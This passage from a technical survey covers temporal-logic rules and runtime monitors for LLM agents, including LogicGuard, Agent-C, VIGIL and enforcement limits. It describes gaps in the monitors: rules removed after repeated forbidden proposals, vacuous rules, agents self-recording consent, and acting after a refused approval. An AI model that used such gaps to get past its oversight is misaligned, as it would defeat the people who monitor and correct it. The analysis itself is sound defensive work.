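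These results are about finite strings. For endless traces, every set of conditional rules still passes the test, but so do some requirements that conditional rules cannot express. One example is G F closed, which requires the agent to close tickets again and again forever. It passes because replacing the beginning of a trace doesn't change whether the trace satisfies it. However, rules that allow a long wait between two closings must allow the pair {} {}, so they also allow a trace of only empty steps, in which no ticket is ever closed.

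Rules that look further ahead have the same limit. The two-step deadline G(open → (closed ∨ X closed ∨ X X closed)) covers three steps at a time, and adding X operators can extend this window. But for any fixed window of k steps, the rules fail in the same way on a version of the two traces with at least k − 1 empty steps before the login and at least k − 1 between the login and the record. Expressing the requirement takes either an "until" or an added proposition that stays true after the login.

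Missions for real robots often combine conditional rules with other kinds of requirement. Menghi and colleagues wrote five scenarios with Bosch and PAL Robotics, including a hospital delivery and a night patrol in a shop. All five contain an immediate reaction and also require the robot to visit or patrol certain places, which conditional rules cannot express.

### LogicGuard: rules written by a language model

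Conditional rules are simple enough for a language model to write from experience. *LogicGuard*, by Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, combines two models. An actor (GPT-4.1) chooses actions, and a critic (o3-mini) reads finished runs and writes rules of the form G(state → X action), where the consequence requires or forbids an action. Software enforces the rules by rejecting actions that break them, as in the Safety Chip. The critic looks for wasteful repetition and for actions that the environment rejected, such as soaking a rag without turning on the tap. It also reviews states in which earlier rules left the actor with no action it could take.

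The researchers tested this on 100 short household tasks from the Behavior benchmark and on the long task of mining a diamond in Minecraft, with five runs per setting. The table shows the results for InnerMonologue, an existing method in which the actor writes down its thoughts and receives feedback after each action.

| Measure | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior tasks completed | 47% | 72% |
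| Minecraft runs that reached a diamond | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean actions to a diamond, in successful runs | 45.5 | 35.8 |
| Failed actions in Minecraft | 23% | 4.5% |

The household result is better supported than the Minecraft result, but it probably overstates how much the rules helped. The critic worked only on tasks the actor had failed, for up to two rounds, so the actor got more attempts at those tasks. Some of the 25 points may come from these retries. A fair comparison would give the actor the same number of retries without rules. The Minecraft means are based on four and five runs, too few to estimate the size of the improvement.

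SayCan, another planning method, showed the most striking change. It started with 19 hand-written rules against illegal actions and failed to make even a wooden tool in five runs, because it kept choosing to explore. After the critic added 15 rules, it reached a diamond in all five runs. Most of the added rules require the next useful action rather than forbid a harmful one. Similarly, 12 of InnerMonologue's 20 rules require an action. One makes the agent craft planks whenever it has logs and no planks.

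Such a rule is part of a plan for getting a diamond, and it would hinder an agent whose goal was to keep its logs. The rule against mining iron ore without a stone or iron pickaxe is useful for any goal in the game. Both rules have the same logical form, so form alone doesn't make a rule task-agnostic.

*LogicGuard* also includes a theorem that limits the number of rules. It considers a run with N observed states and rules whose conditions each hold in at least one of them. If every state must keep at least one legal action, the theorem concludes, the critic can write at most N distinct rules. The proof assumes that N observed states give at most N conditions. However, many conditions can hold in the same state. Suppose that a run has one state, in which the agent has a log and no planks, and one action, "explore". The critic could write all of these:

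- G(log → X ¬explore)
- G(¬plank → X ¬explore)
- G((log ∧ ¬plank) → X ¬explore)
- G(true → X ¬explore)

All four conditions hold in the observed state, and every action except exploring remains legal. The theorem allows one rule here, but there are four. With n propositions, simple conjunctions alone give 2ⁿ conditions that hold in each state. The bound appears to need the extra assumption that the critic writes one condition per observed state and pairs it with the action taken there. This would be natural if each condition described its state completely, but then the rules would not apply to states the agent has not visited. The critic's rules are useful because their conditions are broader than complete descriptions of single states.

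Another feature weakens the guarantee during a run. If the actor triggers a rule more often than a fixed threshold, the software removes the rule so that the actor can explore other strategies. This is sensible for a mistaken rule about efficiency but dangerous for a safety rule, because an actor that proposes a forbidden action often enough will eventually be free to take it. Agents can safely use both kinds of rule only if the software distinguishes them and never removes a safety rule.

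### Rules whose condition never occurs

A conditional rule is true of every trace in which its condition never occurs. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits the first formal definition of this problem, called "antecedent failure", to Beatty and Bryant in 1994. Later researchers extended the idea to other temporal formulas and called it vacuity. A monitor never reports a violation of a vacuous rule, so the result looks like a success.

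Wrong names are a common cause of vacuous rules. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, examined 905 rules that two language-model systems had written for two chip designs, and 244 (27%) were vacuous. Several used signal names that did not exist in the design, so their conditions could never become true. The usual coverage figures stayed high despite this. Rules for agents can contain the same mistake. In *LogicGuard*, one of the critic's rules for SayCan refers to `obs_has_wooden_pickaxe`, while the list of propositions contains only `obs_has_wood_pickaxe`. If the software used the rule as printed, the rule probably never took effect.

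A faithful translation can also be vacuous. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) found that 12 of 113 clauses in access-control policies covered no request at all. One policy restricted "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. Three independent attempts to formalise that restriction all produced a clause with no effect. The clause is harmless for now and would apply if someone registered a private receiver, so it should stay, but nobody should count it as tested.

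Sometimes the condition does occur, but the labelling function misses it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 47 vacuous checks in a published catalogue of agent workflows. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched for citations with a pattern built from its own list of genuine ones, so it never examined a made-up case from an unknown law reporter. In LTL terms, the rule G(citation → genuine) was right, but the label "citation" was applied only to citations that resembled genuine ones.

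Finally, a trained agent can learn to avoid the condition. Bacchiani illustrates this with a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and, if it visits a trigger square, visit a reset square at some point afterward. Two eight-move routes satisfy this specification, so an evaluation that reports only success cannot distinguish the route that visits the trigger and then the reset from the one that visits neither.

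Bacchiani's test replaces the consequence with "false" and checks whether the compliant runs still satisfy the formula. For a conditional rule, this turns G(p → q) into G ¬p, so the proposed vacuity score is the share of compliant runs in which p never occurs. A score near 1 for G(refund → approved) might mean that no customer wanted a refund, or that the agent had stopped paying refunds. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs runs in which a refund is due. It also helps to write one short trace by hand in which the condition holds and the consequence fails, to confirm that the monitor reports a violation.

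### Rules that leave no legal action

Two sensible rules can conflict when both apply at once. For example, G(p → X a) requires a at the step after p, while G(q → X ¬a) forbids a at the step after q. A trace in which p and q never hold at the same step can satisfy both rules. On infinite traces, the rules together imply G ¬(p ∧ q), a prohibition that neither rule states. If p and q do hold at the same step, a violation is already unavoidable, but a monitor that checks each rule separately will report it only at the next step.

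Two of the rules that *LogicGuard* lists for InnerMonologue can conflict. One requires the agent to craft planks if it has logs and no planks. The other requires it to mine a diamond if one is nearby and it has equipped an iron pickaxe. An agent that reaches the diamond with the pickaxe equipped, a spare log and no planks must do both, but it can take only one action at a time. When rules conflict, the software falls back on a minimal set of hand-written rules. The InnerMonologue runs had no hand-written rules, so the fallback would have left the agent with no rules at all.

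A checker can look for clashes between rules before the agent runs. If each rule demands or forbids one action, the checker can compare rules in pairs to see whether both conditions can hold at once. This finds every clash except those in which several rules together forbid every action. *NOMOS* runs similar mechanical checks on each candidate rule, including whether the rule blocks itself and whether it requires contradictory states. It also checks that each rule applies to the right tools. One requirement for user confirmation had been applied to eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed permission just to look up a flight's status. Rules that pass these checks can still lead to a dead end several steps ahead, which a shield has to detect.

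### Misplaced brackets and missing operators

By convention, G applies only to what immediately follows it, so G p → X q means "if p holds at every step, then q holds at the second step", whereas G(p → X q) means "whenever p holds, q holds at the next step". *LogicGuard* makes this mistake in an example meant to stop an agent from crafting a second wooden pickaxe. Because of an extra bracket, the formula applies only if the agent has a pickaxe at every step, so an agent that starts without one satisfies it whatever it crafts. The rules listed in the appendix are bracketed correctly.

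The mistake can even turn a safety rule into a liveness property. G coral → X ¬coral is false only when the robot is in coral forever, so it is equivalent to F ¬coral, "the robot is outside the coral at some point", and no finite log can show a violation.

Other mistakes are more common. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, only 2 of 398 translations from English into LTL were wrong merely for lack of brackets. Errors with G appeared 64 times, mostly as omissions. The right side of an implication refers to the current step unless it contains an X, but some participants assumed that it refers to the next step. Two short traces are enough to expose all these mistakes in the reef rule, because the robot enters coral in both.

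| Formula | Mistake | {} {coral} {}, then empty steps | {} {coral} {coral}, then empty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(coral → X ¬coral) | none | accepted | rejected |
| G coral → X ¬coral | misplaced bracket | accepted | accepted |
| coral → X ¬coral | missing G | accepted | accepted |
| G(coral → ¬coral) | missing X | rejected | rejected |

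## Writing rules about order with until and its alternatives

An agent may have to wait for a login before it opens a customer's record. Conditional rules over the propositions read and auth cannot express this requirement, but either of LTL's two "until" operators can. The two operators differ in what they require if no login ever happens. A developer can also write the rule in the form G(condition → consequence) by adding a proposition that stays true after the login or by using operators that refer to earlier steps.

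### Strong and weak until

The strong until (U) is the weak until (W) plus a requirement that the awaited event occurs:

p U q = (p W q) ∧ F q.

The formula p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q, where p W q is short for (p U q) ∨ G p. If p U q holds, then p W q holds by definition, and F q holds because p U q requires q to be true at some step. Conversely, suppose that p W q and F q both hold. Then either p U q or G p holds. If G p holds, then q is true at some step because F q holds, and p is true at every step before it, so p U q holds.

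For the login rule, p is ¬read and q is auth. The table shows four runs, each followed by empty steps.

| What happens | Trace | ¬read U auth | ¬read W auth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer logs in and the agent opens the record | {auth} {read} | accepted | accepted |
| The agent opens the record before the login | {read} {auth} | rejected | rejected |
| The customer logs in and needs nothing from the record | {auth} {done} | accepted | accepted |
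| The customer asks about opening hours and leaves | {} {done} | rejected | accepted |

The two operators give different results only on the last run. The agent did nothing wrong in that run, so the weak until is the right choice for this rule. The strong until would require the agent to get every customer to log in, whether or not they wanted to.

The Safety Chip shows how this plays out during a run. Yang and colleagues used the weak until for their rule about the bookshelf, but the strong until for the rule against picking up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge:

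¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer).

Their monitor lets the agent stop only when the automaton is in an accepting state, so a robot with a task unrelated to food could not finish until the salmon was in the freezer. If the house contained no salmon, the robot could never finish. The tasks in their main experiment were all achievable under their constraints, so this second failure could not have occurred there.

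*CaMeLoT* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, has separate templates for "b may happen only after a" and "b may not happen until a". The second uses the strong until, so it also requires a to happen, although the two phrases sound interchangeable in English. The templates are written in CTL, a branching-time logic, and apply to every path through the plan. One of the example agents investigates security alerts and must confirm which computer is affected before isolating it from the network. This rule is written as a strong until, so a plan that dismisses a false alarm without calling the confirmation tool breaks it, even though the agent is supposed to dismiss false alarms and the plan isolates nothing.

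Sometimes the strong until is what the author wants. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* gives this rule for a program that acquires a resource:

always (ACQUIRE imply ((not KILLED and not CRASHED) until RELEASE)).

The documentation explains the rule as "RELEASE must happen before KILLED or CRASHED". A program that holds the resource forever also breaks the rule, even if it is never killed and never crashes. This is sensible for a shared resource. With a weak until, such a program would pass.

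In the kernel rule, ACQUIRE triggers the until. It is easy to leave out such a trigger and simply put G in front of an until, because most safety rules begin with G. The formula G(¬read W auth) applies the weak until at every step, including the step at which the agent opens a record. Since ¬read is false there, the weak until can hold only if auth is true at that same step. The formula is therefore equivalent to G(read → auth), which rejects the correct run {auth} {read}. The login rule needs no G, because the until already covers the run from its first step.

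If the login must come strictly before any read and the labelling function can merge several calls into one step, the formula should be ¬read W (auth ∧ ¬read).

### A proposition that stays true after the login

As the earlier proof showed, any set of conditional rules that accepts the trace {} {auth} {} {} {read} also accepts {} {} {read}. Suppose the labelling function now adds a proposition, logged_in, that becomes true at the login and stays true. The two traces become:

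- {} {auth, logged_in} {logged_in} {logged_in} {read, logged_in}
- {} {} {read}

The label {read} without logged_in occurs only in the second trace, so the same-step rule G(read → logged_in) can tell the two apart.

The labelling function needs one stored bit for this. It starts the bit at false, and at each step sets logged_in to true if auth is true now or logged_in was true at the previous step. LTL can also pin down the new proposition by itself, with one statement about the first step and three conditional rules:

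- logged_in → auth
- G(auth → logged_in)
- G(logged_in → X logged_in)
- G(¬logged_in → X(logged_in → auth))

The first line has no G, so it applies only to the first step. Without it, a trace could begin with logged_in already true, and the rule about records would never forbid anything. Conditional rules cannot single out the first step, so the starting condition needs a separate line that does not follow the conditional form.

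*CaMeLoT* builds such propositions automatically. When a plan calls a confirmation tool, *CaMeLoT*'s model of the plan sets confirmation_seen to true and keeps it true in every later state. The refund rule in the customer-service example, G(refund → approved), depends on a similar proposition, since approved stays true from the supervisor's decision until the agent pays the refund.

The technique extends to every safety formula. A program can run the formula's automaton alongside the agent and record the automaton's current state as a proposition, which reduces the rule to G ¬broken. But the memory is then in the code, so a reviewer who sees only G(read → logged_in) cannot tell whether logged_in becomes false when the customer logs out, or whether a failed login also sets it.

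A rule in *CaMeLoT*'s security example is meant to ensure human approval before the agent isolates a computer, blocks an address or disables an account. The rule's consequence is the proposition request_ir_approval_called, which becomes true when the agent calls the tool that asks for approval. Unless that tool waits for the answer and stops the plan after a refusal, the agent can ask, be refused, and isolate the computer anyway without violating the formula.

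### Operators that refer to earlier steps

The other way to return to the conditional form is to let the consequence refer to the past. Past-time LTL adds past counterparts of "next", "eventually" and "until".

| Operator | Name | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| Y φ | previous | i > 0 and φ is true at i − 1 |
| O φ | once | φ is true at some j ≤ i |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at some j ≤ i, and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i |

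The login rule becomes G(read → O auth), which means that whenever the agent opens a record, the customer has logged in at that step or earlier. This formula accepts exactly the same traces as ¬read W auth. If the agent opens a record with no login at or before that step, both formulas fail. Otherwise, both hold. If there is a login, no access comes before the first one, which satisfies the weak until. If there is no login, there is no access, so the weak until holds because ¬read is always true.

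*LEANGUARD* (2026), a policy language for tool-using agents, defines its past operators "previous", "once" and "since" as mirror images of future ones. It lists the agent's history with the newest event first and reads that list as a finite trace. Moving forward along the list means moving back in time, so "previous" becomes "next", "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until". A theorem establishes that the program that evaluates a policy always agrees with this definition.

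Past operators become more useful when permission can end. Suppose the agent must not open a record after the customer logs out, unless the customer has logged in again. With "since" this takes one conditional rule:

G(read → (¬logout S auth)).

With the weak until, it takes two parts, one for the start of the run and one for the time after each logout:

(¬read W auth) ∧ G(logout → (¬read W auth)).

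The two versions are equivalent, but the past-time one puts all the conditions for opening a record in one place, which is how people tend to state permissions.

"Since" can also make sure that the agent uses an approval only once. Let grant mean that a supervisor approves a refund at this step. The rule G(refund → O grant) would let one approval cover any number of refunds. The rule

G(refund → Y(¬refund S grant))

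requires an approval after the previous refund. It is slightly too strict, because two approvals in a row followed by two refunds also break it. Tracking how many approvals are left would take a counter, which LTL lacks.

Some permissions expire after a set time rather than when an event occurs. Each temporal operator in *LEANGUARD* takes a time window, so a rule could require a login within the last fifteen minutes. Plain LTL cannot express such windows because it represents the order of steps but not the time between them.

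Past-time consequences also avoid a problem with finite runs. The rule G(coral → X ¬coral) requires a robot in a reef to leave at the next step. If the run ends inside the reef, whether it satisfies the rule depends on the convention used. The past-time version, G(Y coral → ¬coral), requires that a robot that was in coral one step ago is not in coral now. It never refers to a step after the run ends, so that run satisfies it under either convention.

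### Every safety property in one form

The login rule and the reef rule illustrate a theorem that a property expressible in LTL is a safety property exactly when it can be written as G ψ, where any temporal operators in ψ are past operators. The theorem goes back to Orna Lichtenstein, Amir Pnueli and Lenore Zuck, whose 1985 paper *The Glory of the Past* brought past operators back into program verification. Zohar Manna and Pnueli later included it in their classification of temporal properties.

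If a trace breaks G ψ, then ψ is false at some step. Since ψ depends only on that step and earlier ones, the trace up to that point is a bad prefix, so G ψ is a safety property. Conversely, given a safety property, let ψ be true at a step when the trace up to that step is not a bad prefix. A trace satisfies the property exactly when none of its finite prefixes is bad, so G ψ expresses the property. The hard part of a full proof is showing that past operators can always express this ψ when the original property came from an LTL formula.

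The conditional rules of the previous section cannot express the weak until, because they can compare a step only with itself or its neighbour, and the login may lie any number of steps back. The weak until is still a safety property, so by the theorem a conditional rule with a past-time consequence can replace it. No such rule can replace the strong until, because it also requires the login to happen eventually (F auth).

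A team writing rules for an agent can therefore express every LTL safety property using G with past operators. Some rules may still be easier to write with future operators, because a short future formula can need a long past one, and people who think of a rule as "from now on, wait for the login" may find until more natural.

### A monitor with one bit per subformula

Past-time rules have an especially simple monitor. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu published it in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002). The monitor stores one bit for each subformula, which records whether that subformula was true at the previous step. When a new step arrives, the monitor computes the new bits, starting with the smallest subformulas. Atomic propositions get their values from the label, and "not", "or" and "if … then" work as usual. The temporal operators use the old bits as well:

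- new(Y φ) = old(φ)
- new(O φ) = new(φ) ∨ old(O φ)
- new(φ S ψ) = new(ψ) ∨ (new(φ) ∧ old(φ S ψ))

All old bits are false before the first step. The last line makes "φ since ψ" true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step ago.

In an example run, a customer logs in, the agent opens the record, the customer logs out, and the agent opens the record again. The monitor for the rule G(read → (¬logout S auth)) checks at each step whether the formula inside the G is true.

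| Step | Label | Old bit for ¬logout S auth | New bit for ¬logout S auth | read → (¬logout S auth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | false | false | true |
| 1 | {auth} | false | true | true |
| 2 | {read} | true | true | true |
| 3 | {logout} | true | false | true |
| 4 | {read} | false | false | false: violation |

At step 2 there is no login or logout, so the bit stays true. The logout at step 3 clears it, so the same action is legal at step 2 but a violation at step 4.

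The formula has six subformulas (read, logout, ¬logout, auth, the "since" and the implication), so six bits are enough, and only the bit for "since" affects the next step. The memory stays the same however long the run is, and the work per step grows in proportion to the length of the formula. An automaton with every state written out could need 2ᵐ states for m bits, but this monitor computes only its current state.

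### Matching the login to the record

Suppose Ana logs in and the agent then opens Ben's record. The labels are {auth} and then {read}, so G(read → O auth) accepts the run, as do the versions with the weak until and with logged_in. All of them require only that somebody logged in, but the company wants the record's owner to have logged in.

With two customers, a developer could define auth_ana, read_ana, auth_ben and read_ben and write one rule for each customer. A shop with a changing list of thousands needs a rule with a variable:

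for every customer c: G(read(c) → O auth(c)).

This is a formula of first-order temporal logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes the same pattern as typical of an agent's obligations, where an irreversible action on an object needs an earlier approval for that object. It names two existing monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, that can decide such rules. To check this formula, a monitor has to remember which customers have logged in, so it needs memory that can grow with the number of customers in the run.

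Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, give an example in which the object is a piece of data. An agent processes video from a car's camera to find moving objects. It estimates the camera's own motion, uses that estimate to compensate for the movement of the car, and produces a mask that marks other vehicles and pedestrians. The policy says that the agent must validate certain intermediate results before a later step uses them. In one run the agent never validated the motion estimate. It did validate the finished mask, which passed every check on its format, so the run looked successful. The formula for the rule is

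G((needs_validation(x) ∧ consume(x)) → O valid(x)),

where O here covers strictly earlier steps only. The variable x matters when an agent handles several results in one run, because without it an earlier check of any other file would satisfy the rule.

A developer can also keep the formula propositional and let the labelling function do the matching. For example, the function could set own_record to true when the record the agent opens belongs to a customer who has logged in, and the rule would be G(read → own_record). This works well for one or two rules, but each new rule about matching needs its own code and stored list.

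### Agent-C: "before" with data

Kamath and colleagues made rules with data the basis of Agent-C, their system for controlling an agent's tool calls, which they published in December 2025. Its main predicate for order is Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂). The meaning in first-order logic, with t and t′ standing for positions in the trace, is:

for every t, if the call at t is to tool P and φ₁ holds, then there is some t′ < t at which the agent called tool Q and φ₂ holds.

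The condition φ₂ can compare the arguments of the two calls. It can also refer to the earlier call's output and to the state of the tools just before the later call. In the rule for looking up an order, φ₂ requires the identity check to be for the order's owner, so Ana's login does not allow the agent to look up Ben's orders.

Agent-C's language covers a different range of rules from the conditional form. It can relate calls any distance apart but has no predicate for the next or previous step, so it cannot express the reef rule. The researchers say they could add such a predicate.

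Combining Before rules can forbid more than intended. Suppose an agent must check a customer's identity and then get a confirmation before it cancels an order. One Before rule could require a confirmation before each cancellation, and another could require an identity check before each confirmation. Together, these rules also forbid a confirmation without an earlier identity check in a run with no cancellation. Kamath and colleagues point out this kind of extra strictness. Past-time LTL avoids it by nesting the operators, as in G(cancel → O(confirm ∧ O identity)).

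When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logic. It uses Z3, an automated solver, to check whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy the rules. If none could, the trace with the new call is a bad prefix, and Agent-C discards the call before it runs. Agent-C accepts a call only when the solver finds a solution, so it also rejects a call if the solver runs out of time.

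After a rejection, the model must generate another call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the call and resume from there. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities that this requires, so for their models Agent-C repeats the prompt and samples a whole new call. If the model uses up its attempts, Agent-C records an error message, which the model sees when it chooses its next action.

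Kamath and colleagues tested this on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. In each setting they added 17 adversarial tasks, in which the user tries to get something the policy forbids. Across all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both 2025 models. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93% of the ordinary retail tasks but only 24% of the adversarial ones.

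Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes without breaking the policy.

| Model and ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

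In the abstract of the conference version, Kamath and colleagues report an overall utility of 66.1% without Agent-C and 69.3% with it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 61.0% and 64.3% for GPT-5. These figures agree with the table when the two settings are weighted by number of tasks. The abstract of the December 2025 version gives higher figures that do not agree with the table weighted this way, with 71.8% and 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.1% and 70.6% for GPT-5.

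Utility improved, but much less than conformance. On airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became compliant in another 30% of runs and completed 1.5% more of its tasks. Blocking a forbidden call evidently seldom led the model to a permitted way of doing the task, perhaps because some tasks had other difficulties.

Smaller models gained more. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Agent-C raised utility on retail tasks from 25.5% to 53.3%. AgentSpec, the rule-based system with triggers and predicates, reached 37.4% on the same tasks. On airline tasks AgentSpec was slightly ahead, at 38.7% against Agent-C's 35.8%, but it let the agent break the policy in about a fifth of runs. Agent-C also increased the average time Qwen3-32B took on ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds.

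The conformance figure is the share of runs whose finished trace obeys the policy, judged only from tool calls, their outputs and the state of the tools. As with the Safety Chip, the design almost guarantees a score of 100%, so a high score is little evidence that the rules capture everything in the written policy.

The difference could matter for rules about user confirmation. For actions that need the customer's explicit consent, the researchers added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records in the trace that the customer agreed. The agent calls this tool itself, so if it misreads the customer's reply or calls the tool without asking, the trace would still conform.

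### VIGIL and TemporalGuard

VIGIL, which also checks tool calls against written rules, writes order as prec(ψ, ψ′), which means that every step matching ψ must come after some earlier step matching ψ′. If the two patterns share a variable, its value must be the same in both steps. VIGIL blocks a call as soon as it violates a prohibition or a precondition, but checks rules about later steps only when the run ends.

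VIGIL also has a form called "until", which takes a trigger, a forbidden step and a resolving step. After the trigger, the forbidden step must not occur before the resolving step does. The resolving step never has to occur, so this is a weak until despite the name. Anyone moving a rule from VIGIL to standard LTL or the Linux kernel's notation would have to change the operator.

Rules that require an earlier event depend on a complete log, because the absence of that event violates them. If the log omits a validation, the monitor raises a false alarm at the next use of the data, and if it omits an unvalidated use, the monitor overlooks a violation. Li and colleagues assume that their log contains every tool call, and accept that VIGIL cannot detect anything an agent does inside an opaque script.

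In 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. This was a harder test than the one on which Agent-C scored 100%, because VIGIL's verdicts had to match labels on real runs, so mistakes in turning a written rule into a formula, or a raw command into an event, counted against it. A language model drafts VIGIL's rules from the written specification, and a deterministic solver applies them.

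TemporalGuard, which Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund and colleagues presented in July 2026, applies past-time logic to conversations. According to *CaMeLoT*, it enforces constraints on the conversation up to the current point. Two members of the team had already worked with past-time rules in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (Cohen and Peled, 2024). They prompted a language model to translate English requirements into past-time LTL and then write a monitor for each formula, checking its own output along the way.

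In a conversation, the rule G(dosage → O allergies_asked) might require a medical assistant to ask about allergies before it recommends a dose. The monitor needs one bit of memory, as for the login rule. Labelling is much harder, because no tool call marks when the assistant asks about allergies, and the labeller has to decide from the wording whether a vague question counts.

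## Writing rules that something must eventually happen

Suppose a customer-service agent must close every ticket it opens. This rule, G(open → F closed), is a liveness property, so no finite run can prove that the agent has broken it. A finite run can't prove that the agent has kept it either, because the agent could always open another ticket and never close it. A monitor that reads the trace step by step therefore stays undecided for as long as the run continues.

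Many rules about household hazards require that something eventually happen. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating household robots and similar agents that run on foundation models, includes "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off" among its safety constraints. This is not a safety property in the technical sense. If the stove has been on for six hours, the agent has not broken the rule, because it may still turn the stove off later. A monitor therefore may have no grounds to report a violation even after the stove has started a fire.

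### What a monitor can report

A monitor sees only the beginning of a trace, so "true" and "false" are not enough to describe what it knows. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts:

- Violated: every endless continuation breaks the formula, so the run so far is a bad prefix.
- Satisfied: every endless continuation satisfies the formula, which makes the run so far a "good prefix".
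- Undecided: some continuations satisfy the formula and others break it.

Every formula in the table below starts as undecided.

| Formula | Can the monitor report "violated"? | Can it report "satisfied"? | Endless runs that stay undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬p | Yes, at the first p | No | Runs without p, which satisfy the formula |
| F q | No | Yes, at the first q | Runs without q, which break the formula |
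| p U q | Yes, if p fails before q occurs | Yes, at the first q, if p held until then | Runs with p at every step and no q, which break the formula |
| p W q | Yes, if p fails before q occurs | Yes, at the first q, if p held until then | Runs with p at every step and no q, which satisfy the formula |
| G(p → F q) | No | No | All runs |

The monitors for strong and weak until give the same verdict on every finite run, because the two formulas differ only on infinite runs where q never holds.

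*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) sorts the operators into two groups, which explain the table. F and U hold only if the awaited event happens at some finite step, called a witness. G and W hold unless something violates them at some finite step. The formula G(p → F q) puts an F inside a G, so each p needs a witness, and another p may always follow.

Bauer and colleagues build the monitor by translating both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata and marking the states in each from which some endless continuation leads to acceptance. The monitor runs both automata on the trace. If the formula's automaton can no longer be in any marked state, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "violated". If this happens to the negation's automaton, the verdict is "satisfied". Neither ever happens for the ticket rule, so the finished monitor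 has a single state with the verdict "undecided".

This result is common. When Bauer and colleagues applied the method to 97 LTL formulas from a survey of real software specifications, 43 produced a monitor of this kind. For the other 54, the number of states was similar to the length of the formula, although in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with that length.

A formula is "monitorable" if, after every finite run, the monitor has either reached a final verdict or can still reach one. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are F q and p U q, which are not safety properties. But the term promises less than it seems to. The formula

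G(refund → approved) ∧ G(open → F closed)

is monitorable, because an unapproved refund could still break it at any time, yet its monitor will never report an unclosed ticket. Each rule therefore needs its own test. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) put the difficulty of that test for LTL between PSPACE and EXPSPACE. For short rules, a developer can simply build the monitor and look for states that lead to no final verdict.

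The three-verdict monitor reports "undecided" in both states of the ticket rule's automaton, "clear" and "owing", because the outcome is still open in each. Software that tracks the two states separately can at least show an operator which obligations the agent has not yet met.

### Stopping, delaying and inserting actions

Detecting a violation is one problem and preventing it is another. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program when it is about to break a policy. His argument has three parts:

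1. The mechanism sees one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself.
2. The mechanism cannot see the future, and the program might end at any moment. If a finite run is unacceptable as it stands, the mechanism must reject it, even if some continuation would have been acceptable.
3. The mechanism must reject every unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

Only safety properties meet all three conditions. The ticket rule fails the second. The run {open} {closed} is acceptable, but a run that ends after {open} is not. To be sure of preventing the bad run, the mechanism would have to stop the agent from opening the ticket. That would enforce the rule but make the agent useless. Stopping the agent after it opens the ticket would leave the ticket open.

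Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reaches a similar limit for a gate, which is software that checks an agent's tool calls and can allow, block or replace each one. Ray requires the gate to let no bad prefix through and to leave compliant runs unchanged. Even if its propositions are always correct, such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and being able to replace calls does not let it enforce more. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it cannot take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come.

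A mechanism that can delay actions can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the agent sends the confirmation, then letting both through. If the confirmation never comes, no payment takes place. However, the agent then has to confirm a payment that has not happened yet, which is impossible if the confirmation needs a transaction number. For the stove, the mechanism would have to wait for the agent to turn it off before letting the agent turn it on.

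A mechanism could also insert the missing action by turning off the stove or closing the ticket itself. But it is hard to choose when to act, because "eventually" sets no deadline. A mechanism that waits for proof of a violation will never act. Closing each ticket as soon as the agent opens it would satisfy the formula but defeat its purpose. In practice, someone has to choose a deadline or use the end of the run as one.

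### Adding a deadline

As the two-step version showed, a deadline turns the ticket rule into a safety property. Schneider notes the same for shared resources: the policy "no user waits forever" becomes a safety property once it sets a maximum waiting time. With a deadline of three steps, the ticket rule is

G(open → (closed ∨ X closed ∨ X X closed ∨ X X X closed)).

Its automaton counts down the steps left for the oldest open ticket.

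| Current state | If the step closes a ticket | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 3 left if the step opens a ticket, otherwise clear |
| 3 left | clear | 2 left |
| 2 left | clear | 1 left |
| 1 left | clear | broken |
| broken | broken | broken |

On the trace {open} {} {open} {}, the automaton moves through "3 left", "2 left" and "1 left" to "broken". The second ticket does not restart the countdown, because the deadline for the first still applies. A deadline of k steps needs k + 2 states, so a deadline of 1,000 steps needs only 1,002, and a program can store the current state in a ten-bit counter.

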